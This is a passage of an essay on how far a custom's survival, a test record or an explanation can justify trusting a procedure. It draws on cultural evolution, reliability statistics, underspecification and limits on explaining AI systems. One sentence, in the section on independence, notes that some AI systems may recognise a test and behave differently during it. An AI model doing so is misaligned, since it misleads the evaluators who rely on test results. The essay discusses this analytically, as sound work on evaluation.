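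According to Roemer (1986) in *Analytical Marxism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed with Elster about whether one has to know the small-scale mechanism to explain something. Cohen thought that a general law could be enough. If a survey of many societies found a custom nearly everywhere it would be useful and almost nowhere else, one could reasonably conclude that its usefulness had something to do with its presence, and work out the mechanism later. Elster replied that some third factor might produce both the custom and its apparent benefit. Henrich has evidence of the kind Cohen wanted for one form of divination in Borneo. Rice farmers, whom it would help, use it much more than foragers do. This is better evidence of a benefit than the practice's age, although the farmers could have learned both rice-growing and divination from the same neighbours.

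Clarke and Heyes, in a demand similar to Elster's, ask Henrich to explain why people should copy well-designed things more often than badly designed ones. People might choose the better hammer because they can see that it works better, but then they have a reason for their choice, and Henrich wants culture to be "smarter than we are". If people can't see the difference, it is unclear why designs should improve. People would then simply accumulate whatever was easiest to pass on, which Clarke and Heyes describe as "optimised for getting copied".

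Clarke and Heyes suggest a repair, though they don't endorse it. People might copy good methods by accident, because the people they copy tend to have good methods. A small tendency would be enough. Suppose that half of all households use a thorough recipe and half use a quick one, but that 60 of the 100 most respected households use the thorough one. If the next generation copies only respected households, 60% of it will use the thorough recipe, and the ratio of thorough to quick will have risen from 1 to 1.5. If copying respected households multiplies the ratio by 1.5 in every generation, 88% of households will use the thorough recipe after five generations, although none of them knows why it is better.

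The tendency could also be absent or reversed. If households earn respect by inheriting land, their recipes may be no better than anyone else's. If they earn it by giving feasts, a recipe that takes up a quarter of the cook's day could make them less respected. Clarke and Heyes examine several of the cues that Henrich lists. Older people may well have better tools, but probably because they have spent years improving them by trial and error, in which case much of the improvement came from individual intelligence. If generous people gain prestige, copying prestigious people might make everyone more generous, but it is harder to see how it would improve a tool. Henrich himself mentions that basketball stars advertise insurance, though their prestige comes from basketball.

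Henrich partly answers the point about the basketball stars by saying that learners also look for signs that a person really believes what they recommend, a habit he says evolved to protect against manipulation. It would help against salesmen, but not against sincere people who are wrong. The remaining disagreement is mostly about degree, since Clarke and Heyes accept that any positive correlation between whom we copy and how good their methods are could produce progress, but for most customs nobody has measured that correlation.

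### How punishment can preserve a harmful custom

Even if people tend to copy better methods, they may not feel free to use them. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) analysed a model in which some people cooperate, punish anyone who doesn't, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, a group of such people is stable, because nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone. The same is true if cooperation is replaced with any other costly behaviour, including one that benefits nobody.

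A simplified example shows how fines can sustain a harmful custom. Suppose a village of 50 people has a custom that takes each follower 5 units of effort a year. Each person's observance also does 20 units of damage, spread equally across all 50 villagers, so each loses 0.4. Someone who gives up the custom alone saves 5.4 units, but loses 49 if each of the other villagers fines them 1 unit, so they keep following it. If the whole village gave up the custom and stopped the fines, every villager would be 25 units a year better off. The fines depend only on whether a person follows the custom, so they would work the same way if the custom were useful.

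The villagers also need a motive to impose the fines. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishing offenders burdens the punisher but benefits everyone, so people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish. Fining the people who don't punish solves this. A villager who would lose 2 units by punishing an offender but 49 by being caught not punishing will punish. Since hardly anybody breaks the custom, villagers rarely have to punish, so maintaining the threat takes few resources. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which norms that leave both individuals and their group worse off can be stable.

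These models show that punishment could preserve harmful customs that are already common, but not how those customs became common or how often punishment preserves them. But the defenders accept that punishment can have this effect. Boyd and Richerson are leading figures in Henrich's school of thought, and Henrich writes that the same sanctions that support cooperation sometimes sustain harmful customs, such as footbinding.

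Their main reply is that groups compete. If punishment can stabilise almost any norm, different groups will settle on different norms, and the groups with more useful ones will tend to grow, win wars or attract imitators. This could restore the link between benefit and survival, but it requires more than the simple argument did. There must be many groups, they must stay different for long enough to compete, and the norm must make a real difference to which of them wins. Competition would put no pressure on a harmful custom that every neighbouring group shares.

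### How much survival should change one's estimate

One can put these points into numbers. Suppose that half of all new practices are beneficial and half are harmful, and that 60% of the beneficial ones and 30% of the harmful ones survive a century. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a surviving practice is beneficial:

$$P(\text{beneficial} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67.$$

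So survival raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.67. If punishment preserves both kinds of practice equally well, their survival rates are the same, and the probability stays at 0.50 whether both rates are 10% or 90%.

The answer also depends on what share of new practices are beneficial. If only one in five is, survival at the original rates raises the probability that a practice is beneficial from 0.20 to just 0.33, so a surviving practice is still more likely to be harmful. The argument's conclusion would then be false even though its first three steps were true.

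A practice's great age may be only weak evidence that it is beneficial if different forces act on different practices. If the same forces acted on all of them, and beneficial practices were twice as likely to survive each century, they would be eight times as likely to have survived after three centuries. A 50% chance that a practice is beneficial would then become 89%. But suppose communities punish people for abandoning 40% of their practices, whether good or bad, and 90% of these survive each century. Among the other 60%, beneficial practices are still twice as likely to survive. The share of surviving practices that are beneficial is 57% after one century and 59% after two, but it then falls, reaching 51% after ten. By then, nearly all the survivors are practices that people were punished for abandoning, and half of those are harmful.

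These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a custom doesn't deserve more credit simply for being older. Much depends on what happened to people who tried to do without it. The custom's long survival is decent evidence in its favour if they were free to stop and neighbours could see how they got on, but very weak evidence if they risked exile.

### What the survivors are good for

A practice can also survive because of its effects even if those effects don't benefit the people who follow it. Clarke and Heyes point out that the contraceptive pill is very well suited to its purpose but lowers biological fitness, the number of descendants people leave. People want many things besides descendants, but selection that worked only through the number of surviving children would eliminate the pill, however much its users valued it.

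Group competition has a similar problem. Clarke and Heyes borrow an example from the writer Jared Diamond: a language may spread because it sounds musical to the neighbours, or because its speakers invade and kill them. A historian who knew only that the language had spread couldn't tell which had happened. A custom of raising boys to be fierce fighters might spread by conquest and make life worse for nearly everyone, including the boys. Hayek's measure of success has the same problem. A rule that doubles a population will probably spread even if it leaves each person worse fed.

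Leaders can select practices too. A rule that people must hand over a tenth of the harvest may last because it pays for the guards who enforce it. Other practices do little except cause people to pass them on. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain can spread without any other merit, and a doctrine that requires believers to teach it to their children has an advantage over one that doesn't, whether or not it is true.

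We can call whatever determined a practice's survival its proxy, as distinct from the good that people want from the practice. For a custom, the proxy might be the number of children, military strength, the ruler's income or ease of copying. Nobody chose it, and usually nobody knows what it was. Sometimes the proxy is close to the good. For example, parents want their children to live, and selection through surviving children would also preserve recipes that keep children alive. The survival argument is therefore much more convincing for food preparation than for, say, rules about who may own land.

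Even a practice that once benefited people may no longer do so. Scholar's Stage points to the shift from high to low birth and death rates that comes with industrialisation. Each stage of this shift lasts only two or three generations, so the conditions that favoured a new custom could be gone before the custom had spread.

### Whether a selection history can justify a belief

So far the question has been whether survival is evidence of benefit. Some philosophers also use history to define what a thing is for. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), developed the idea of a proper function, which is roughly what a thing's ancestors did that explains why things of that kind still exist. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but we have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function and the noise isn't. A thing can have a function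 that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few do.

Peter Graham, in *Warrant, functions, history*, adds that the effect must benefit something. He takes up an example of clay crystals that build dams in streams. The dams trap sediment, which forms more crystals of the same kind, so the crystals exist because they build dams. But nobody would say that building dams is their purpose, since nothing benefits from it. On Graham's account, an item $X$ in a system $S$ has the function of doing $Z$ if $X$ does $Z$, doing $Z$ benefits $S$, and $X$ exists in $S$ because of that benefit.

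Graham uses this to explain warrant, his word for what most philosophers call justification. In *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, he holds that a belief has warrant, at least at first sight, if it comes from a normally working process whose function is to form true beliefs, and which does so reliably in normal conditions. Normal conditions are those in which the process did the work that explains why it persists. So a selection history can help justify a belief even if the believer doesn't know about it. This also suggests an answer to the case of Norman the clairvoyant. If a prankster gave Norman his power yesterday, the fact that it yields true beliefs does not yet explain why it persists, so his belief about the President has no warrant.

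The history doesn't have to be long. Graham discusses Swampman, an imaginary creature that appears when lightning hits a log and happens to produce an exact copy of Barack Obama. Swampman's heart has no function at first, but it gains one once its pumping has helped keep Swampman alive and so kept the heart itself in repair. Learning by trial and error can create functions too. A child learning to tie a shoelace tries various movements, and the successful ones persist because they succeeded.

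Under this theory, some customary beliefs may have warrant and others may not. If Henrich's conjecture is right, the hunters' ritual of reading the cracks in a heated shoulder blade as a map survived because it scattered their hunts. Its function would then be to make hunting unpredictable, not to form true beliefs, so the hunters' belief that game lay in a certain direction would have no warrant. The manioc cook's case is different, because children who believe their elders about which foods are safe are more likely to live. The habit of believing elders about food may well have the function of producing true beliefs. If it does, the cook has warrant for believing that the root is safe when she prepares it in the traditional way, though she may have none for her explanation of why.

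This doesn't rescue the survival argument, for two reasons. First, Graham's account requires a process to have the right history, and for most customs the only sign of such a history is that they have survived. Someone who infers from a custom's survival that people kept it for its benefits, and then trusts it because of that history, still has only its survival as evidence. Second, Graham holds that warrant continues outside normal conditions, so that even a brain in a vat, whose experiences are all false, can have warrant for its beliefs if its faculties are working as they should. This may be right about whether the believer has done anything wrong, but someone deciding whether to rely on an old method in a new place needs to know whether it will work there.

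### Selection in a trained network

A trained neural network also has a selection history, in the sense that variation, testing and retention made it what it is. People change customs through mistakes, accidents and deliberate tinkering, and most of these changes are probably useless. Gradient descent, by contrast, makes only the changes that it calculates will lower the loss.

Testing a neural network during training is fast, and engineers can record which examples it trained on and how the loss changed. They can also retrain it from different starting weights to see how much of the result was luck, but nobody can rerun a village's history to make the same check.

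The case for a network is strongest on retention. Elster's demand for a feedback mechanism is easy to meet, because programmers wrote the mechanism down. Clarke and Heyes's question about why better designs should spread also has a clear answer, which is that the training rule changes the weights to reduce the loss. A network has no neighbours who punish it for changing. The closest parallel to the village with the harmful custom is a network in which every small change to the weights raises the loss, although a very different set of weights would do much better.

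But training selects the network for its score, and the score may differ from what people want. Suppose a hospital trains a network on 1,000 old chest X-rays. A hundred of the patients had pneumonia, but the doctors noticed only 80 of them and recorded the other 20 as healthy. A network that finds all 100 cases disagrees with the records 20 times, so it scores worse than one that repeats the doctors' mistakes and matches the records perfectly. Training will push the weights towards repeating the mistakes. Here the proxy is agreement with the doctors, and the good is finding pneumonia.

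With a custom, the proxy is usually obscure, but with a network, anyone who has access to the training code can read it, so people can argue about whether it is the right one. The disadvantage is that training responds only to that proxy. Selection among customs is slow and noisy, but it can pick up harms that nobody thought to measure. If a recipe slowly makes people ill, the households that use it may shrink or lose standing even if nobody works out the cause. If a network's constant alarms exhaust the nurses, and the loss doesn't include exhaustion, more training won't correct the problem.

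Companies and customers also select among finished networks when they decide which to release and which to keep paying for. This is closer to the selection of customs and has the same weakness, since people may keep a system because it is pleasant to use or because their competitors have it. This selection may also matter for Graham's theory. A network's weights have their values because those values lowered the loss, and lowering the loss doesn't obviously benefit anything. But if a hospital keeps a network because its diagnoses help patients, the network may acquire a proper function as part of the hospital.

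The survival argument therefore applies to networks only in a narrow form. Surviving training is good evidence that a network scores well on cases like those it trained on, and better evidence than the survival of most customs provides for anything. It isn't evidence of benefits that the score didn't measure. There is little reason to presume that a network's odd behavior contains latent wisdom, as Burke would presume of an old prejudice. The behavior might be a clever way of lowering the loss, but it could equally be a spandrel, left over from the arbitrary weights the network started with.

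## How much a record of good results can prove

A test record is better evidence than mere survival because somebody has counted the successes and failures, so one can calculate which failure rates the count rules out. The calculation is simplest for a clean record, which contains no failures.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that a procedure fails with probability $p$ in each case, whatever happened in the other cases. It then gets through $n$ cases without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a long clean record would take surprising luck, so statisticians usually rule out any value of $p$ that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

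$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a procedure has had no failures in $n$ cases, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. At that confidence, 300 cases without a failure show that the rate is below about 1%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication could still have a true complication rate of almost 5%.

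The ceiling is a pessimistic limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A new operation with no deaths in 30 patients has a ceiling of 10%. It could easily still be safer than an old operation with 20 deaths in 1,000 patients, an observed rate of 2%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare treatments may lead decision makers to weigh a pessimistic figure for one against a realistic figure for another.

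95% confidence also doesn't mean a 95% probability that the rate is below the ceiling. To get a probability, one has to say how likely each possible rate was before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful answers. If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful answers, and the only two possible harm rates, 1% and 0.5%, seemed equally likely beforehand, the result lowers the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would lower the probability of the higher one only to about 44%. The test is therefore quite good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

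### What independence and sameness require

The derivation assumed that cases are independent and that $p$ is the same for every case. Three hundred X-rays of 30 patients, ten from each, may be closer to 30 independent cases than to 300, because a system that reads one image of a patient correctly will probably read the other nine correctly too. The ceiling would then be nearer 10% than 1%. Three hundred safe meals made by one cook with manioc from one field are little evidence about other cooks and other fields. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control programs that learned by trial and error, makes its trials independent by separately drawing the starting state and random disturbances for each one.

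For a record of good results to predict later results, the procedure must stay the same, and the test cases must come from the same mix as the cases it will handle in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Some AI systems may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case the results would mislead even if the test cases were perfectly chosen.

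How developers decide when to stop testing also matters. Suppose a developer attempts a repair after each failure and restarts the count, but the repairs do nothing. If the system fails in 1% of cases, it will still get through 300 in a row without failing after about 1,900 cases on average. Reporting only that last run would make the system look better than it is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. It gives a ceiling on the probability that the next case will bring a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and the ceiling stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop. The ceiling doesn't limit how much harm such a failure would do.

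### Telling 90% from 80%

Most records contain some failures, and people often want to know which of two procedures is better. Hinton stipulated his surgeons' cure rates of 90% and 80%, but a hospital would have to measure them. With $n$ patients in each group, the difference between the observed rates varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

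With 20 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 11 percentage points, which is more than the difference the hospital is looking for. Even if the machine were better by that difference, the human surgeon would do at least as well in about a quarter of such comparisons.

Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). Meeting both standards requires a true difference of about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard deviations. Setting $0.10 = 2.8\sqrt{0.25/n}$ gives $n = 196$, so the hospital needs about 200 patients in each group. Telling 90% from 85% would take about 680 per group. The groups must also be alike, which is why trials assign patients at random. If the machine got the easier patients, the comparison would be biased in its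 favor, and adding more patients in the same way would not remove the bias.

### A weakness that the test misses

A procedure errs in 0.5% of ordinary cases and in 90% of a rare kind of case. The rare kind makes up 0.1% of all cases, so the overall error rate is

$$0.999 \times 0.005 + 0.001 \times 0.9 \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. A random test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of containing none of the rare kind. Even if it contains one, the testers will probably see six errors or so instead of five, and have no reason to think that one of them is special. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including a single rare one.

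If the rare kind grows to 20% of cases, perhaps because the hospital has opened a new clinic, the error rate rises to $0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.184$, or about 18%, although the procedure hasn't changed. This is distribution shift, a change in the kinds of cases a procedure handles from those used to select or test it. The old record was accurate only for the earlier mix of cases.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a general result of this sort. Roughly, if a test is likely to contain very few cases of a condition that later becomes common, no analysis of the system's outputs can reliably estimate how well it will perform then. In the example, the expected number of rare cases in the test was one.

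If the testers knew which rare kind of case to look for, they could collect three on purpose and expose the weakness with a probability of 99.9%, higher than 1,000 random cases would give. They could also estimate the error rate at the new clinic by multiplying the error rate for each kind of case by its expected share and adding up the results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this reweighting when existing test cases don't match the mix expected in use. But reweighting works only for kinds of case that somebody has thought to separate.

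### When one failure is too many

An average success rate treats all failures alike. If one control system stalls harmlessly once in 1,000 runs and another destroys the plant once in 100,000, the second has the higher success rate. Operators choosing between them need to know the rate of destructive failures separately, and a record long enough to estimate the average may be far too short to estimate that rate.

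In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a computer system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take about 114 years on average. The requirement isn't absurdly strict, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

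Repairing faults as they appear doesn't remove the limit. Butler and Finelli discuss an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 repairs, but each remaining fault would appear less often than the last, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

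Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. No feasible test can show that very reliable versions fail independently. Joint failures could be a thousand times more common than independence implies and still happen only once in ten million hours, in which case a century of testing would probably reveal none.

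Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by Bayesian reasoning. They consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours and a 90% chance of one within the next 9,000. A different prior would change these figures. But an observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that there is an even chance of a million hours without failure only if they were nearly convinced of it before the test.

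None of this shows that such systems are unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products have turned out to be extremely reliable, but people learned this by using very many copies. They also mention a British guideline for nuclear power stations, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Anyone who needs better protection has to add separate safeguards, which is sensible when the software's record can't show whether it is reliable enough.

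The same arithmetic applies to old customs. A century without famine is compatible with an annual risk of almost 3%, even if each year counts as an independent case. The record may also be clean only because nobody survives to report the failures. If a custom gives each of 1,000 villages a 1% chance of destruction every year, about 370 will remain after a century, and the people in each can truthfully say the custom has never failed them.

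### Equal scores, different behavior

Different procedures can also get the same test score, so the score doesn't show which one we have. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training method underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data.

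Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day at the start and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Infections grow early on at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so one can estimate that difference from early data, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Even if a model matched the early data perfectly, a health ministry could not tell from that which peak to expect.

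Neural networks that score almost the same on one test can also differ much more on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, all scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images. Copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on many more images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but their scores still varied several times as much as on the standard test.

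Pixelated images are an artificial test, but the researchers found a similar pattern in ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test, though the new-camera set had only 287 images. A hospital that bought such a camera couldn't tell from the standard scores which copy to install.

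Underspecification is different from a shortcut that training rewards. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink helped it predict the diagnoses in its data, so every well-trained copy would tend to use it. In an underspecified case, a copy that would work in the new setting may score just as well as one that wouldn't, and the developers get one or the other by chance. For the same reason, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that even a good result on new kinds of data may be an accident.

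### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

If future cases come from the same mix as the test cases and the procedure stays the same, a large enough record predicts the success rate. An explanation of how the procedure works would help in deciding whether a measured success rate of 90% will hold elsewhere, but it wouldn't make that rate any higher.

One can write the error rate in a new setting as

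$$\sum_k e_k q_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the error rate for cases of kind $k$ and $q_k$ is that kind's share of the new cases. Testers can measure each $e_k$ in the old setting, and a survey of the new one can supply each $q_k$. But the counts don't show that the list of kinds is complete, or that each $e_k$ will stay the same after the move. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how to certify AI agents from test results, says that its certificates depend on assumptions of this sort, which audits do not test.

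Someone who knows the mechanism has grounds for those assumptions, because they know what the result depends on. A cook who knows that bitter manioc contains a poison, and that grating and standing help to remove it, has reason to expect the recipe to work in another village with similar roots. She also has reason to worry if the new roots contain more of the poison or if people there skip the two days of standing, but not if their pots are a different colour. In the epidemic example, D'Amour and colleagues note that researchers can estimate $D$ from data on the course of infection in patients, and $\beta$ from data on how often people meet. Those estimates could rule out one of the two forecasts before the peak.

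A record of good results helps most when small changes have small effects. Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers can build a structure to withstand more stress than it will meet, and so expect it to be dependable under ordinary stress. Software often has no comparable scale, and a slightly different input can cause a completely different failure. To judge whether a neural network's past results in reading X-rays apply to images from a new camera, one would need to know which features of the image it uses and whether the camera preserves them.

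Knowledge of a mechanism can also be wrong or incomplete. Littlewood and Strigini make this point even about mathematical proofs that a program is correct. Such proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. So a known mechanism still needs testing in the new setting, but testers can use it to choose which cases to try first. Without a known mechanism, they have to draw a fresh sample in the new setting and count results from zero.

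## What explanations add and where they run out

People often can't repeat a procedure exactly, because a material has run out or the job is slightly different. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, argue that people who have learned the reasons for a technique can change it so that it still works. They imagine an apprentice who watches adults wrap sinew around an arrow shaft just below the stone tip. The wrapping is mainly there to stop the shaft from splitting, though it looks as if it holds the tip on. If she has to make arrows without sinew and thinks it held the tip, she may replace it with a copper ring, and the shaft will split on the first impact. She will look for something that binds the shaft, such as a cloth wrap, if her teachers explained the sinew's real purpose.

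O'Madagain and Tomasello also think that reasons help learners choose what to copy. A storm would show which knots hold a canoe, but someone could lose a canoe in it. It is safer to ask the owners why they chose their knots, and copy the one who explains that the tide can't loosen her knot but she can undo it with a single tug.

This is a theoretical argument with imaginary examples. O'Madagain and Tomasello accept that people can pass on and improve techniques they don't understand. The apprentice with the copper ring also has a false reason, and she might have done better with none, since she would then have looked for whatever was most like sinew. But people can correct a reason once someone has stated it. In another example, people believe that hawk feathers make good arrows because hawks fly fast. Someone then notices that the feathers work because they form a spiral on the shaft, and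 that twisted turkey feathers work even better.

Reasons also help people find errors in a system that scores well on tests. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) discusses a system that might find that pneumonia patients with asthma tend to recover. The likely cause is that doctors treat them more aggressively. A hospital that used the system to decide who could safely go home might send away patients who needed that treatment. Testing the system on old records wouldn't expose the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in them did recover. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a favourable sign could spot the problem quickly.

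People can use the reasons for a decision about them to object to it. Zerilli imagines a tool that gives a prisoner a high risk score partly because he is Hispanic and has a sibling convicted for union picketing. If the prisoner learned this, he could challenge the score in court without knowing anything else about the tool.

### Where reasons stop

If a surgeon says she operated because a scan showed a tumour, one can ask why she trusts the scan, and then why she trusts the studies that tested the scanner. Ancient sceptics pointed out that such a chain of reasons must go on forever, return to an earlier reason, or stop at a claim nobody has given a reason for.

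Even the step from reasons to a conclusion raises this problem. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll has a tortoise accept that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise then asks why it must accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds the premise that if the first two premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too, and asks why it must draw the conclusion from all three. Each new premise leaves the same gap, so at some point one has to make the inference without another premise that permits it.

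So every procedure's reasons run out somewhere, and this can't be a decisive objection to an opaque system. Goldman's reliabilism deals with the regress by allowing a reliable process to justify some beliefs without further reasons. But some stopping points are better than others. The computer proof of the Four Color Theorem ends in small steps that a mathematician can check individually. Duede and Davey's imaginary network gives a single verdict on each graph, so a mathematician who suspects an error has no smaller step to examine.

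### What a short explanation must leave out

A short explanation of a complicated system can't describe everything the system does. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a version of this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. If an explanation is much shorter than the shortest program for the model, the two must give different answers on at least one input, because otherwise the explanation would be a shorter program for the model. The theorem is sound but weak, since that input could be one nobody will ever enter.

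Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the system performs. Let $L$ be the length in bits of an explanation from which one could compute the system's behaviour exactly, $q(y \mid x)$ the probability the system gives to the right output $y$ for input $x$, and $C(y \mid x)$ the length of the shortest program that turns $x$ into $y$. Leaving out small terms, their result is

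$$L + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(y \mid x)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}\left[C(y \mid x)\right].$$

The second term is small when the system predicts the right output well. The inequality holds because the explanation and a correction to the system's prediction together make a program for the right output $y$, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. Suppose the right outputs need a million bits on average and the explanation is two pages long, or about 40,000 bits. The system must then leave about 960,000 bits per output unpredicted on average, so it performs badly.

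Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations of AI will always be incomplete. This is reasonable for systems that produce images or long texts, but the inequality rules out almost nothing for a system that only answers yes or no. Each output is one bit, which a very short program can produce, so the right-hand side is tiny. The inequality therefore doesn't show that a court's risk tool or a pneumonia detector has no short and complete explanation. Shortness is also only a minimum requirement, as Suzuki and Wang say. For example, a compressed file is shorter than the original but much harder to read.

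### What the results on feature attribution prove

Many explanations of AI decisions are feature attributions, which give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, measure contributions against a baseline, such as the average case or an all-black image. Both are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output on the baseline. They are also linear, so if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the number it would get on its own.

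Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these properties can make the numbers useless for predicting what would happen if a feature changed a little, which is often what people want to know. Suppose a lender's model considers only how much of their credit limit applicants use. It gives a 20% chance of approval to the baseline applicant, who uses none, and 50% to an applicant who uses 30%. Completeness requires the method to attribute the whole 30-point difference to credit use. But this applicant's chance of approval might rise or fall if they borrowed a little more. The attribution is 30 points either way, so the applicant can't use it to decide whether to borrow more or less.

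Their general theorem concerns any test that uses only the attributions to decide how a model behaves near a case. For instance, one might test whether the output depends on a watermark in an X-ray. Sensitivity is how often the test detects the dependence when it exists, and specificity is how often it correctly finds none. For every complete and linear method, the worst-case values satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

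A coin flip achieves 50% on both, and no test of this kind is guaranteed to do better.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is flexible enough to behave in any way inside that neighbourhood and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks normally meet these conditions, but linear models don't, and the methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem also requires any guarantee to cover the worst model in the class, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and comparing the attributions with what happened when they changed the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case sometimes did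 much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

They also describe a method that does work, which is to change the feature many times and see what the model does. With about 20,000 runs, this method can test whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output of a suitably smooth model, detecting a real effect more than 90% of the time and never reporting a false one. For a single feature, their formula gives a similar result with five runs. Experimenting on a black box in this way can answer a specific question without showing how the model works.

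In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that, for some models, no method of explanation can both show people how to change a decision and give similar people similar explanations. Van Erven's trouble getting a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired one of their examples. Suppose that a program accepts photographs in which the person and the background differ in brightness by at least 10 units, and that the applicant can change the difference by at most 10. An applicant who is 1 unit brighter than the background has to become brighter, and one who is 1 unit darker has to become darker, so applicants with almost identical photographs need opposite advice.

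That shouldn't trouble anyone much, because both pieces of advice are true. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of options instead of one, and show that some models, including linear ones, avoid the conflict.

The evidence about retraining is more awkward for anyone who wants to give reasons to a rejected applicant, because retraining a model can change those reasons. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, point out that if two features are closely correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. In their example of a lending model, income is the most important feature in about half of the retrained copies, and debt-to-income ratio is in the rest. They report some such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets, though this figure comes from their own survey in a preprint. Each ranking could still be correct for the copy it describes,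 but a lender who says "your income was too low" may be giving a reason that depends on which copy training happened to produce. Similarly, a hospital can end up by chance with the copy of a classifier that fails on a new camera.

These explanations are hard to check because there is usually no independent record of why the network gave its output. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose trusting an explanation more when several methods produce it. They add that each method must first give consistent results on related cases, since several methods can agree and all be wrong. Agreement and consistency together would still not rule out errors that the methods share.

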